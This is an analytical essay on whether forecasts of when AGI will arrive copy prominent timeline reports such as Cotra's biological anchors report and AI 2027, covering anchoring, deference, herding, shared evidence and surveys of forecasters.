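# Do AI timeline forecasts copy prominent published reports, and how can one tell?

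## The reports, the forecasts and why copying would matter

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI systems will match or surpass people at most kinds of work. They come from forecasting websites, prediction markets, surveys of AI researchers, and timeline reports, which are published works that argue for a date or a probability distribution over dates. Most forecasters summarize their view as a median date, by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened. A date seems more credible when several sources roughly agree on it, but how much more depends on whether the forecasters reached it independently. If they took their dates from the reports, their agreement with the reports adds little evidence.

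On 11 October 2022, the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, was 2039. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, recorded this figure, based on 314 forecasters, in a review of published timelines. The review also lists a personal median of 2040 for Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, who had written the best-known timeline report of the period. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 only ten weeks earlier. Metaculus users may have followed Cotra, she may have followed them, or both may have reacted to the same news about language models. The similarity could also be a coincidence, since the two were not forecasting quite the same event.

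The two distributions agree less well away from their medians. In Epoch AI's figures, the Metaculus crowd gave AGI a 29% chance of arriving by 2030 and an 83% chance by 2100, while Cotra gave 15% and 97%. If the crowd had adopted her whole distribution, its probabilities for both years would have been closer to hers. The comparison is rough, though, because Epoch AI filled in some of its values by fitting curves. Forecasters can also easily copy a median without copying the rest of the distribution.

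### The biological anchors report and AI 2027

Open Philanthropy commissioned Cotra's biological anchors report to inform its spending. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, an essay on a widely read blog, estimates that the foundation held most of the money in AI safety, which gave people in the field a practical reason to care which AI timeline it believed.

The method estimates when a developer could first afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI, meaning one with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. To estimate the computation needed, Cotra used reference points from biology, or anchors, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime or the computation evolution performed to produce that brain. By Epoch AI's account, these run from about 10^24 operations to about 10^52. She spread 90% of her probability across the anchors, according to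 a separate Epoch AI summary, and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. To estimate what developers could afford, she projected the price of computation and their willingness to spend. She also allowed for better algorithms, which lower the amount of computation needed. In a simplified example, transformative AI needs 10^35 operations. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 10^23, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. If computation, adjusted for better algorithms, grows 3.6-fold a year from there, the rate the essay attributes to Cotra's assumptions, it reaches 10^35 in about 22 years, in 2042. At 10.7-fold a year, the rate the essay takes from later data, it reaches 10^35 around 2032. Cotra's full calculation used all her anchors, with different weights, and gave a median near 2050.

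Sources give different years for that median. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives roughly 2050, with about a 15% chance by 2036. Epoch AI gives 2052, and Astral Codex Ten gives 2053. Anyone looking for forecasts that copy the report has to consider all three years.

Cotra (2020) posted *Draft report on AI timelines* on the forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020 and asked readers not to share it widely in a "low-bandwidth way", such as by posting its key graphics on social media. In August 2022 she moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040. She had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative, and deep learning had continued to improve with scale. A day later, Stein-Perlman (2022) reduced the update to its main result in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, so forecasters could have seen Cotra's median without opening her report. One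 commenter wanted the title to mention the 15% chance by 2030 as well, so that nobody would think the years before 2040 were safe.

AI 2027 came out on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote it as a story with dated events, in which AI companies automate their own programming and then AI research, which speeds up further progress. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call AI 2027 the most detailed public statement of the view that more computation and AI-assisted research will bring AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s.

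The year in AI 2027's title is earlier than its authors' own median dates. A quantitative forecast that accompanied the story had two versions, with medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that outdoes the best human programmers. Lifland, who worked on that forecast, allowed for the model being wrong, and in April 2025 his own median was 2030 for the superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI. Kokotajlo's date was closer to 2027, but by late 2025 he had moved it to about 2030, according to Sarma and colleagues. So a reader who copied from AI 2027 might have written down 2027, 2028, 2030 or 2031, and a search for forecasts that cluster at 2027 would miss most of these. The authors' organisation, the AI Futures Project, also revises its dates regularly, and in its second-quarter update for 2026 it reported that they had become slightly earlier.

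### The forecasts

Metaculus has two long-running AGI questions, and people often quote one as if it were the other. The weaker question requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test, solve a set of pronoun puzzles, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (the American college entrance exam) and master the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The stronger question, which is the one behind the 2039 figure, requires a system to pass a longer, adversarial Turing test with images and audio, score highly on exam and programming problems, and assemble a model car with robotic hardware. In late July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a median date of August 2028 for the weaker question and October 2032 for the stronger.

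In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The surveys are valuable here because the respondents are a different population from Metaculus users, and many may never have thought about a timeline report.

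The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP surveys a panel of experts repeatedly, with new questions each round, and released its first results in November 2025. The Institute also questions superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-range questions. Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records, makes its own forecasts. In January 2023, eight of its members gave a median forecast of 2043, considerably earlier than the team had forecast in September 2022.

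On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens by a set date, so a contract's price serves as a rough probability of the event. Traders use play money on Manifold and real money on Kalshi and Polymarket. Metaculus is a similar site, but its users submit probabilities and earn scores for accuracy instead of trading, so it is not a market.

The medians of these sources are not directly comparable, mainly because each source asks about its own event.

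| Forecast | Event | Median date | When stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors report | Developers can afford to train transformative AI | about 2050 | September 2020 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | about 2040 | August 2022 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | One system passes four set tests | 2039 | October 2022 |
| AI Impacts survey, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060, then 2047 | 2022, then 2023 |
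| AI Impacts survey, occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2164, then 2116 | 2022, then 2023 |
| Lifland, AI 2027 | AGI | 2031 | April 2025 |

In the two AI Impacts rows, the 2023 medians for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, although the two sound like nearly the same thing, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. The form of the question also matters. Respondents who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put an even chance of machines doing every task 34 years away, compared with 17 years for those who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives a median of 2050 for LEAP's experts. That median is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, where AGI means a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in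 every mainly non-physical occupation.

All this complicates the October 2022 match. Cotra's 2040 was a date for transformative AI, while the Metaculus users' 2039 was a date for a machine that can, among other things, assemble a model car. Careless copying would carry a number unchanged from one definition to another, but forecasts of different events can also fall on the same year by chance.

### What agreement is worth

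Sarma and colleagues found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computation had all moved towards earlier dates. They write that the consistency of this shift across "independent methods strengthens the signal", and add that all the methods have significant limitations. The inference is sound only to the extent that the methods are independent. Their review synthesises existing forecasts and does not test this, but it does give some reasons to doubt it. The models based on computation include the biological anchors report, which they describe as "shaping expectations" across research, industry and government, where survey respondents and forecasters work. They also warn that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. They still rate the robustness of the shift as high, on a scale meant to reflect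 independence as well as consistency.

Some of the links appear in Epoch AI's January 2023 review, which lists five forecasts based on judgement rather than an explicit model: Metaculus at 2039, Cotra at 2040, Samotsvety at 2043, the AI Impacts survey at 2059 and Holden Karnofsky, then a senior figure at Open Philanthropy, at 2060. Cotra's forecast came from an updated version of her own model. Karnofsky drew on several of the models that Epoch AI reviews. Samotsvety recruited its members partly for their success on Metaculus. Only the survey has no such link, and it gave one of the two latest dates. This is at most weak evidence of influence, since Karnofsky knew the biological anchors report well and gave an even later date. But even if nobody copied, five forecasts with these connections provide less evidence than five independent ones.

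Copying a forecast's date also copies the errors behind it. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. Astral Codex Ten, using later estimates, puts the true figure nearer 200% and attributes most of the lateness of the report's forecast to this one assumption. Cotra based the assumption mainly on a single paper, about how quickly researchers had reduced the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier, and said she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Forecasters who took 2050 from the report also took on that assumption, probably without knowing it. Forecasters who worked from other considerations would have made different mistakes, and averaging their forecasts can cancel some of them.

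Copying can be reasonable for the person who does it. Someone with no view on how much computation the brain does may well forecast better by adopting Cotra's date than by inventing one. But a third person who counts both dates as independent evidence will overestimate the support for that date.

### Anchoring, deference, herding and common evidence

Suppose a Metaculus user's forecast is close to Cotra's. To explain why, we need some idea of the user's independent impression, which is what the user would believe without giving weight to other people's conclusions.

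Anchoring is a pull on a forecaster's estimate towards a number she has seen, stronger than the information in that number warrants. Suppose her independent impression is 2070. She reads "2040" in a headline, adjusts to later years from there, and stops at 2055, although the headline gave no argument for 2040. She may sincerely believe that she ignored the headline.

To defer is to knowingly adopt another person's estimate because you trust their judgement. A user who has spent an afternoon on the question is deferring if she enters Cotra's estimate of 2040 because Cotra has spent years on it. If asked, she could say that this was her reason.

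Forecasters herd when they place their forecasts closer to other people's than their own information supports. Suppose a user's analysis points to 2070, and she still thinks 2070 is right after seeing a crowd median of 2039 and allowing for what the crowd might know. She enters 2050 anyway, because she would rather be wrong with others than alone. A crowd can also herd around a date that came from a report, and then even members who have never heard of the report will repeat it.

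Forecasts can move together without copying when forecasters respond to the same evidence. One of Cotra's reasons for moving her forecast to 2040 was that progress on several AI benchmarks had exceeded forecasters' predictions. Those results were public, so a Metaculus user could have drawn the same lesson and moved their forecast to an earlier date that same month without having heard of Cotra.

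A single forecast can contain several of these. Someone might defer to the biological anchors report in 2020 and then revise her forecast on her own as each new model comes out, until little of the original date remains. Two forecasters who use the same evidence are not fully independent either, because a misleading benchmark would mislead them both even if they judged it separately.

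## How a published date can move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster moves her date for AGI from 2070 to 2055 in the month after she reads a report that gives 2040. She may have anchored on the number, learned from the report's arguments, deferred to its author, herded towards other forecasters, or reacted to news that the author had also seen. The author may also have taken 2040 from existing forecasts. Her new date alone doesn't tell us which explanation is right. We also need to know, for example, who else moved, when, and whether they would move again if the report turned out to contain a mistake.

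### Anchoring on a number

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. The number was irrelevant to the question, but a 55-point gap between the anchors produced a 20-point gap between the estimates, or 36% as much. Payments for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

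People can also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. In an experiment described by Tversky and Kahneman, two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 in the group that saw the numbers in rising order and 2,250 in the group that saw them in falling order. The correct answer is 40,320. According to Tversky and Kahneman, the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little. Someone who works through the first half of a timeline model and guesses the rest could make the same mistake without seeing anyone else's date.

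Psychologists still disagree about why anchoring happens, but the effect itself is much better established. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* found no evidence that people start at the anchor and adjust in one direction. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* collected 2,601 effect sizes, about half of which compare a high anchor with a low one, and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). The effect remained large after adjustment for extensive publication bias. If forecasters' median dates had a standard deviation of 20 years, an effect of this size would put a group that saw a late date 16.5 years behind a group that saw an early one. A single report should have a smaller effect, because its readers would be compared with people who saw no date. The effects also varied widely between studies, and *Anchoring in economics*, a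 meta-analysis of 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept, found only a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported.

Schley and Weingarten found weaker effects, or none, when the anchor was random or when people saw a number without comparing it with the quantity in question. A forecaster who scrolls past the title *AI 2027* makes no such comparison, so the title may have little effect on her forecast. With input from the scenario's authors, Metaculus ran a series of questions about whether its predictions would come true on time. Answering those questions makes a forecaster think about the scenario's dates much more directly.

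Forecasting sites reward accuracy, but this may do little to protect their users from anchoring. Schley and Weingarten found smaller effects in studies with incentives, though those studies may have differed in other ways too. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested incentives directly in preregistered experiments with 1,968 participants and found that they made little or no difference. Anchors had larger effects when they were more extreme or more informative about the answer. A date from a respected timeline report is informative, so it is a stronger anchor than a random number. This also makes anchoring harder to prove, because some movement towards the date is justified.

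Anchoring should move the forecasts of people who saw only a report's date and not its argument. The clearest test would randomly assign forecasters to see different dates. Another test would use unrelated questions to identify easily anchored forecasters, then check whether their forecasts are closer to the reports' dates. This second test depends on measuring each person's susceptibility to anchoring, and Röseler, Weber and colleagues concluded in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, after examining more than 50,000 anchored estimates, that such measures are not reliable.

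### Learning from the report's arguments

A report can also move a forecast for good reasons. Experiments on advice-taking measure how far people go. A participant makes a numerical estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and may then revise her own. For a timeline report, the revision would be

new estimate = own estimate + w × (report's date − own estimate)

where w is the weight of advice. A forecaster with w = 0 ignores the report, and one with w = 1 adopts its date. Our forecaster moved from 2070 to 2055 after reading 2040, so her w was 0.5.

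*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon et al., 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average w of 0.39. At that weight, our forecaster would have moved to about 2058. The weight depended mainly on how good participants thought the adviser was. When they had no information about the adviser's quality, the weight also depended on the type of question. It was 0.35 for questions with an objective answer and 0.55 for subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock price forecasts. The question of when AGI will arrive seems closer to the uncertain kind.

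| What participants knew about the adviser | w | 2070 becomes, after reading 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of low quality | 0.32 | about 2060 |
| Nothing either way | 0.37 | about 2059 |
| Signs of high quality | 0.48 | about 2056 |
| Nothing either way, uncertain question | 0.55 | about 2054 |

These weights are probably somewhat too high. When Bailey and colleagues corrected for publication bias, the weight for high-quality advisers fell from 0.48 to 0.41. Researchers also usually record a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average.

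The weight w that a forecaster should give a report's date depends on how accurate she and the report's author are. If they are equally accurate and their errors are independent, she should on average do best by moving halfway to the report's date. If they are not equally accurate, the best w is her own error variance divided by the sum of both variances. For example, if she typically misses by 20 years and the author by 10, w should be 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8, and she should move to 2046. An expert who knows more than the author should move much less than halfway, so w = 0.5 could be too much for one reader and too little for another.

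In experiments, people tend to give advice too little weight. The participants in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* missed an average of 13% of the accuracy they could have gained from advice. They favoured their own judgement even in one experiment where they were told how accurate they and the adviser were. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists two explanations from earlier research. People may anchor on their own first estimate, and they can see their own reasons but not the adviser's. The second explanation applies less to timeline reports, which explain their reasoning at length, so a careful reader might give a report more weight than these experiments suggest.

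Measuring w outside the laboratory is difficult because few people write down a date before they read their first timeline report. Even when we can measure it, w doesn't separate learning from anchoring. The random number from the wheel moved estimates by 36% of the gap between anchors, which is close to the average weight of 39% that people give to real advice. The two figures come from different procedures, so the match may not mean much, but it does show that people could shift their estimates by an ordinary amount with or without good reason.

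A forecaster's response to an error found in the report is more revealing. In the simplified version of Cotra's calculation, the later estimate of how fast computation grows brings the date forward from 2042 to about 2032. A forecaster who had learned from the model would move towards 2032 once she accepted the new growth rate. If she had only anchored on 2042, the new rate might not affect her forecast at all.

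A forecaster can also learn from a report without changing her median. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* distinguishes changes to a person's best guess from changes to the probabilities she gives to all possible answers, and examines how advice can make people overconfident. If a forecaster with a median of 2040 reads a report that also says 2040, she has no reason to change her median, but she may narrow her range because someone agrees with her. A study that tracks only medians would not detect this change.

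### Deference to the author

A forecaster who defers completely adopts the report's date, so her w is 1. An average of w across many people can hide the fact that some of them defer completely, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* points out. Imagine 100 forecasters who all say 2070 until a report gives 2040. If everyone moves 40% of the way, all 100 forecasts become 2058. If 40 of them adopt the report's date and 60 ignore it, the mean is again 2058, but nobody's forecast is 2058. The median in this second case is still 2070, but it moves to 2040 if another 11 people adopt the report's date.

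Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed several advice studies, including one on forecasting, and found that the weights people give to advice cluster at 0 (ignoring it), at 1 (adopting it fully) and somewhere in between. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues) analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, though in some studies more people declined the advice than compromised. Full adoption was relatively rare. If forecasters treat timeline reports in the same way, most of a report's influence would come from forecasters moving partway towards its date, and we should not expect a large spike in forecasts at that date.

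The weight people give to advice also depends on how far it is from their own estimate. In one of the studies that Himmelstein reanalysed, participants estimated distances between European capitals and discounted advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 might therefore dismiss a published forecast of 2027 but move halfway towards one of 2050. This is compatible with the finding that extreme anchors have larger effects, because anchoring studies measure the size of the shift, while w measures the shift as a share of the gap. A small share of a 43-year gap can be more years than a large share of a 20-year gap.

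If forecasters defer to an author, their forecasts should change when the author's forecast does. Someone who deferred to Cotra's 2050 median in 2020 should have moved to 2040 in August 2022, even if they saw only Stein-Perlman's short post with Cotra's new date. Someone who had instead learned from the original model would want to know which inputs had changed. Repeating an author's details, such as a 15% chance by 2036, as well as the median can also indicate deference. The most direct method is to ask people whom they defer to, as at least one survey has done.

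Deference can also pass through several parties. Suppose research group A publishes a date of 2040. Policy institute B cites A's date in a briefing, and forecaster C adopts it, citing B. A then sees C's forecast and takes it as confirmation. In this deference cascade, three parties appear to agree, but only A has made an estimate.

The cascade can make A too confident without changing anyone's date. Suppose A's estimate has a standard deviation of 15 years. If A treats C as an equally accurate and independent source, the combined estimate will appear to have a standard deviation of 15/√2, or about 11 years, when the true uncertainty is still 15 years.

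A partial cascade is harder to notice. If B moves halfway from their own estimate towards A's date, and C moves halfway from theirs towards B's, A's date still has a weight of one quarter in C's forecast. C's date will differ from A's, and C may never have heard of A.

People are bad at allowing for this kind of repetition. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people predict a student's final grade average more confidently from a first-year record of all Bs than from one with many As and Cs. Consistent inputs feel reliable, but they are often consistent because they are redundant, and independent inputs of the same quality allow a more accurate prediction. Three forecasts of 2040 that all derive from one report can likewise inspire too much confidence because they agree.

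Some forecasters try to prevent cascades by publishing a forecast closer to their independent impression than to the view they would act on. This helps only as far as they can separate the two, which is hard for someone who has discussed timelines with colleagues for years.

### Herding for reputation or score

Herding can protect a forecaster's reputation. Suppose everyone else says AGI will arrive in 2040. If she says 2070 and it arrives in 2040, her mistake will stand out. If she says 2045 and it arrives in 2070, everyone else will be wrong too. Colleagues can react to an unusual forecast immediately, but it may take decades to be proved right.

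Scoring can also encourage herding when a question is settled by other people's opinions, because forecasters then do best by predicting those opinions. If an outside event settles the question, a well-designed scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score for reporting what they believe.

LEAP's AGI question is of this second type. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year they expect this to happen. AGI here means a commercially available system that meets the panel's performance standard and costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of majority agreement before 2100, and the experts' median year of 2050 is conditional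 on that agreement.

A panelist might expect AGI in 2035 but think most of her colleagues won't accept that it qualifies until 2042. Her best answer is then 2042, and anyone who reads this as her date for AGI will be wrong by seven years. She has answered the question honestly, so she hasn't herded in the ordinary sense. But she has an incentive to think about how her colleagues judge AI, and if everyone on the panel does this, their answers may be closer together than their own views. The incentive is weaker than it would be if the question asked what the panel believes today, because the future panel will have seen what happens in the meantime.

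An earlier LEAP question led to a public dispute about the same issue. The Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The Institute's report originally presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

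Critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it otherwise. She should expect a share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. That is her best answer under squared-error scoring, which the Institute used. Under absolute-error scoring, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. So the same belief can lead to an answer of 23%, 36% or 20%, depending on how she understands the question and the scoring. At least one panelist, a superforecaster, said that he had misread the question.

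The Institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question's design, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and that a panel vote gives the Institute a result to score forecasts against. They added that even a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens could still make a useful prediction of how colleagues will vote. They also thought the error had little effect on the report's main findings, which rested on several pieces of evidence. The critics accepted that they were disputing only one of 18 questions, but it was one of the few about AI progress in general.

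The defence gives a reason to ask panelists to predict the panel's answers, but those predictions still aren't the panelists' own views of AI. The critics suggested asking for both predictions and personal views, which would solve most of the problem and also help detect herding. The predictions alone don't show how much of the apparent agreement came from the question. We could see this if panelists' own probabilities were widely spread while their predictions of the panel were close together.

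On other questions, herding should make forecasts bunch together once forecasters can see the crowd's forecast, even without news about AI. Forecasters who care about their reputation should also give different dates in private than in public. A timeline report matters to this kind of herding mainly if its date has become the crowd's date.

### Common evidence

News can arrive while a survey is open. LEAP collected the answers to its AGI question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. In the same survey, panelists forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by the research organisation METR. When the survey opened, the longest was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that that result was already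 within the range of panelists' median forecasts for December.

Panelists who answered in the last few days of the survey could take account of a METR result that earlier respondents didn't have. If a well-known author had published an earlier AGI date that week, someone who simply compared forecasts from before and after might have credited the author with any shift that METR's result caused. People who write timeline reports follow METR too, so the result could have moved the published date and the panel's forecasts separately.

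If common evidence explains a shift, people who have never heard of the report should also change their forecasts, and they should do so when the evidence comes out. The size of the change should also depend on the subject, so a result about software tasks should affect forecasts of automated programming more than forecasts of robots that can assemble a model car. A co-movement test therefore has to compare the timing of forecast changes with the timing of both evidence and reports.

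Shared evidence and the influence of a report are not always easy to separate, because people often learn about evidence from reports. A forecaster who first sees METR's data in a timeline report and draws her own conclusion has responded to the data, but the report's author chose which data to include. If the author left out a result that pointed to a later date, both forecasts may be too early for the same reason, even though she didn't copy the author's date.

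### When the author follows the crowd

People who write timeline reports also read other people's forecasts. Cotra's 2022 update cited AI beating forecasters' predictions on several benchmarks, so she was following at least some of them. This isn't evidence that she took her date from a crowd. But an author who doubts a model's output may well find it easier to publish a result close to the Metaculus median than one 30 years away from it. If that happens and forecasters then cite the report, the deference cascade began with their own forecasts.

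Checking whether a crowd forecast moved before a report came out is a poor way to tell which influenced the other, because the report's author may have settled on a number long before publishing it. A co-author of AI 2027 has explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. He moved to 2028 before they had finished, but they kept the original year to avoid rewriting a nearly complete draft. So even if a crowd forecast had reached 2027 shortly before the scenario was published in April 2025, the scenario's year could not have come from it. Drafts, notes and citations are better evidence of what an author had seen and when.

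Even when the dates of forecasts are reliable, their order can suggest copying that did not happen. A crowd that updates daily will usually react to a new AI model before an author who revises a report once a year. The author will then seem to follow the crowd, although both are responding to the model. Similarly, an author who notices new evidence early will seem to lead the crowd, even if the crowd later responds to the evidence itself.

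### What each route leaves in the data

| Route | What the forecasts would tend to show | What else would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A shift towards the report's date, even among people who saw only the number | An experiment that shows forecasters different dates at random |
| Learning from the report | A shift in the median or the range, and another one after a correction to the report's inputs | Forecasters' written reasons, and forecasts from before they read the report |
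| Deference | Some forecasts exactly at the author's date, and new shifts whenever the author revises it | Citations, and answers to the question of whom people trust |
| Herding | Less spread once the crowd's forecast is visible | Private forecasts, or separate questions about a panelist's own view and the panel's |
| Common evidence | Similar shifts among readers and non-readers when news comes out | Records of who read the report, and the dates of other news |
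| The author follows the crowd | A shift in the crowd before the author settles on a date | Drafts, notes and the author's citations |

Some pairs of routes can never be told apart using only the dates people give and when they change them. Anchoring and reasonable learning can produce the same shift in the same week, and they differ only in whether the information justified it. Learning can also look the same as deference, because a reader who accepts an author's whole argument will give the same date as someone who just trusts the author. If the crowd's median already matches the report, a forecaster who moves towards it could be herding or deferring. And if the author and the crowd react to the same evidence at different speeds, whichever moves first can appear to have influenced the other.

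## Asking forecasters, and comparing readers with non-readers

A researcher who wants to know how a report influenced forecasters can ask them where their dates came from, or compare people who know the report with people who don't.

### Asking whom forecasters defer to

In October 2022, Sam Clarke posted *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022) on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Clarke suspected that few of the people who stated a date had worked it out for themselves, and that everyone's knowledge of timelines came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". If so, forum users were wrong to treat each other's dates as independent evidence.

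In the comments, Evan Gaensbauer described a possible example from 2018. More than a dozen people had told Gaensbauer that AI would soon reach a certain capability and, when asked why, said that a lot of smart people they trusted were saying so. Gaensbauer asked a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from others, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but anyone who treated these as a dozen separate forecasts would have counted his forecast a dozen times.

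Ninety-one users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered the survey in Clarke's post. They ranked the three sources they deferred to most on AI timelines, and could name themselves by answering "inside view", meaning their own independent impression. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports that respondents named themselves and Cotra at least twice as often as anyone else. Next came Kokotajlo, Karnofsky, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Each of these four got roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below them. Clarke also gave first choices more points than second and third choices, which changed the order slightly but not the overall picture.

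Two of the five people whom respondents named most, Cotra and Kokotajlo, had written or would later co-write the best-known timeline reports. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report together because they rely on similar assumptions or arguments. A respondent who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano might therefore have had little more than one source.

The respondents mentioned Metaculus and the surveys of AI researchers less often than Clarke had expected. A report's predicted date therefore probably reached them more through trust in its author than through a crowd forecast influenced by the report. Other groups may differ. Vasco Grilo pointed out in a comment that Epoch AI had given more weight to Metaculus and Samotsvety than the respondents did, and less to Cotra.

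The respondents were probably not typical even of forum users. Anyone could take the survey, and Clarke had advertised it in a post urging people to be open about deference. Clarke thought people with their own views might have been keener to respond, partly because having such views is "cool". A commenter added that even anonymous respondents might not want to admit to themselves that they had no view of their own, and suggested reading the results as an answer to "Who do people claim to defer to?" One respondent later wrote that they might have answered "inside view" when they really had intuitions picked up from the people around them and disagreements with other people's methods. They thought Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had influenced them a good deal. If many respondents did the same, the survey understates deference.

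Respondents may also have disagreed about what counts as deferring. Another commenter, Emrik, described someone who hears that AI is a certain number of years away for various technical reasons. She may believe that the reasons changed her mind when they only gave her an excuse to trust the speaker. The speaker also chose which arguments to present, so she may not have heard the best counterarguments. If she reports an independent impression, she is being honest, but her date still depends on the speaker's.

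Clarke asked only for names, so we can't tell from the results how far anyone moved. A respondent who shifted five years towards Cotra's date and one who copied it exactly would have given the same answer. If Clarke had also asked for respondents' current dates and their dates in July, we could check whether the people who named Cotra had followed her August move to 2040.

### Reasons in forecasters' own words

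Karnofsky explained his reliance on other people's work in much more detail. In a 2021 blog post, he estimated a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He listed the work behind these numbers and acknowledged that much of it came from Open Philanthropy, which he co-led. Three of his sources gave probabilities that readers could compare with his own.

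| Forecast, as Karnofsky gave it | By 2036 | Around 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors report | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors, a report that reasons from how long researchers have tried to build AGI | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own forecast | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |

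Karnofsky wrote that his best guesses were similar to those of the biological anchors report. The report almost certainly influenced him, but his forecast isn't a copy of it. He didn't say how much weight he gave each source. The average of the three probabilities for 2100 is 57%, so he probably gave less weight to the lowest one or considered other things as well. He also gave the report's median as about 2055, while other sources give 2050, 2052 or 2053.

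At least one group of forecasters used Karnofsky's post. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, each team wrote up the main arguments behind its members' forecasts. Rose Hadshar quotes many of these write-ups in an analysis written with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. One team called Karnofsky's probabilities "very thoughtful numbers" because he had drawn on several approaches. It also cited Cotra's move to an earlier date, the Metaculus forecasts and the AI Impacts survey, and said it might be wise to "defer somewhat" to people who had thought hard about the question. If its members gave separate weight to Cotra and Karnofsky, they counted the biological anchors report twice.

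In the passages Hadshar quotes, only this team cited Cotra or Karnofsky as a reason to expect AI sooner. Another team objected that the biological anchors method assumes no major bottlenecks remain. Several teams argued that AI experts tend to be too optimistic about the pace of progress. Even the team that favoured some deference thought Metaculus users were underestimating how hard it would be for one AI system to master several tasks. So some forecasters openly deferred to Cotra or Karnofsky, but others knew the same work and argued against it.

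### The persuasion tournament

Comparing readers of a report with non-readers doesn't by itself measure the report's influence, because people choose what to read. Someone who already expects AGI soon has more reason to open a timeline report. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, who rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 5. Average agreement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about was 3.18 among academics and 1.86 among AI safety researchers. The safety researchers also knew more of the field's concepts. They may have changed their minds because of what they read, or gone into the field because they already expected AGI soon, and a single survey can't distinguish these explanations.

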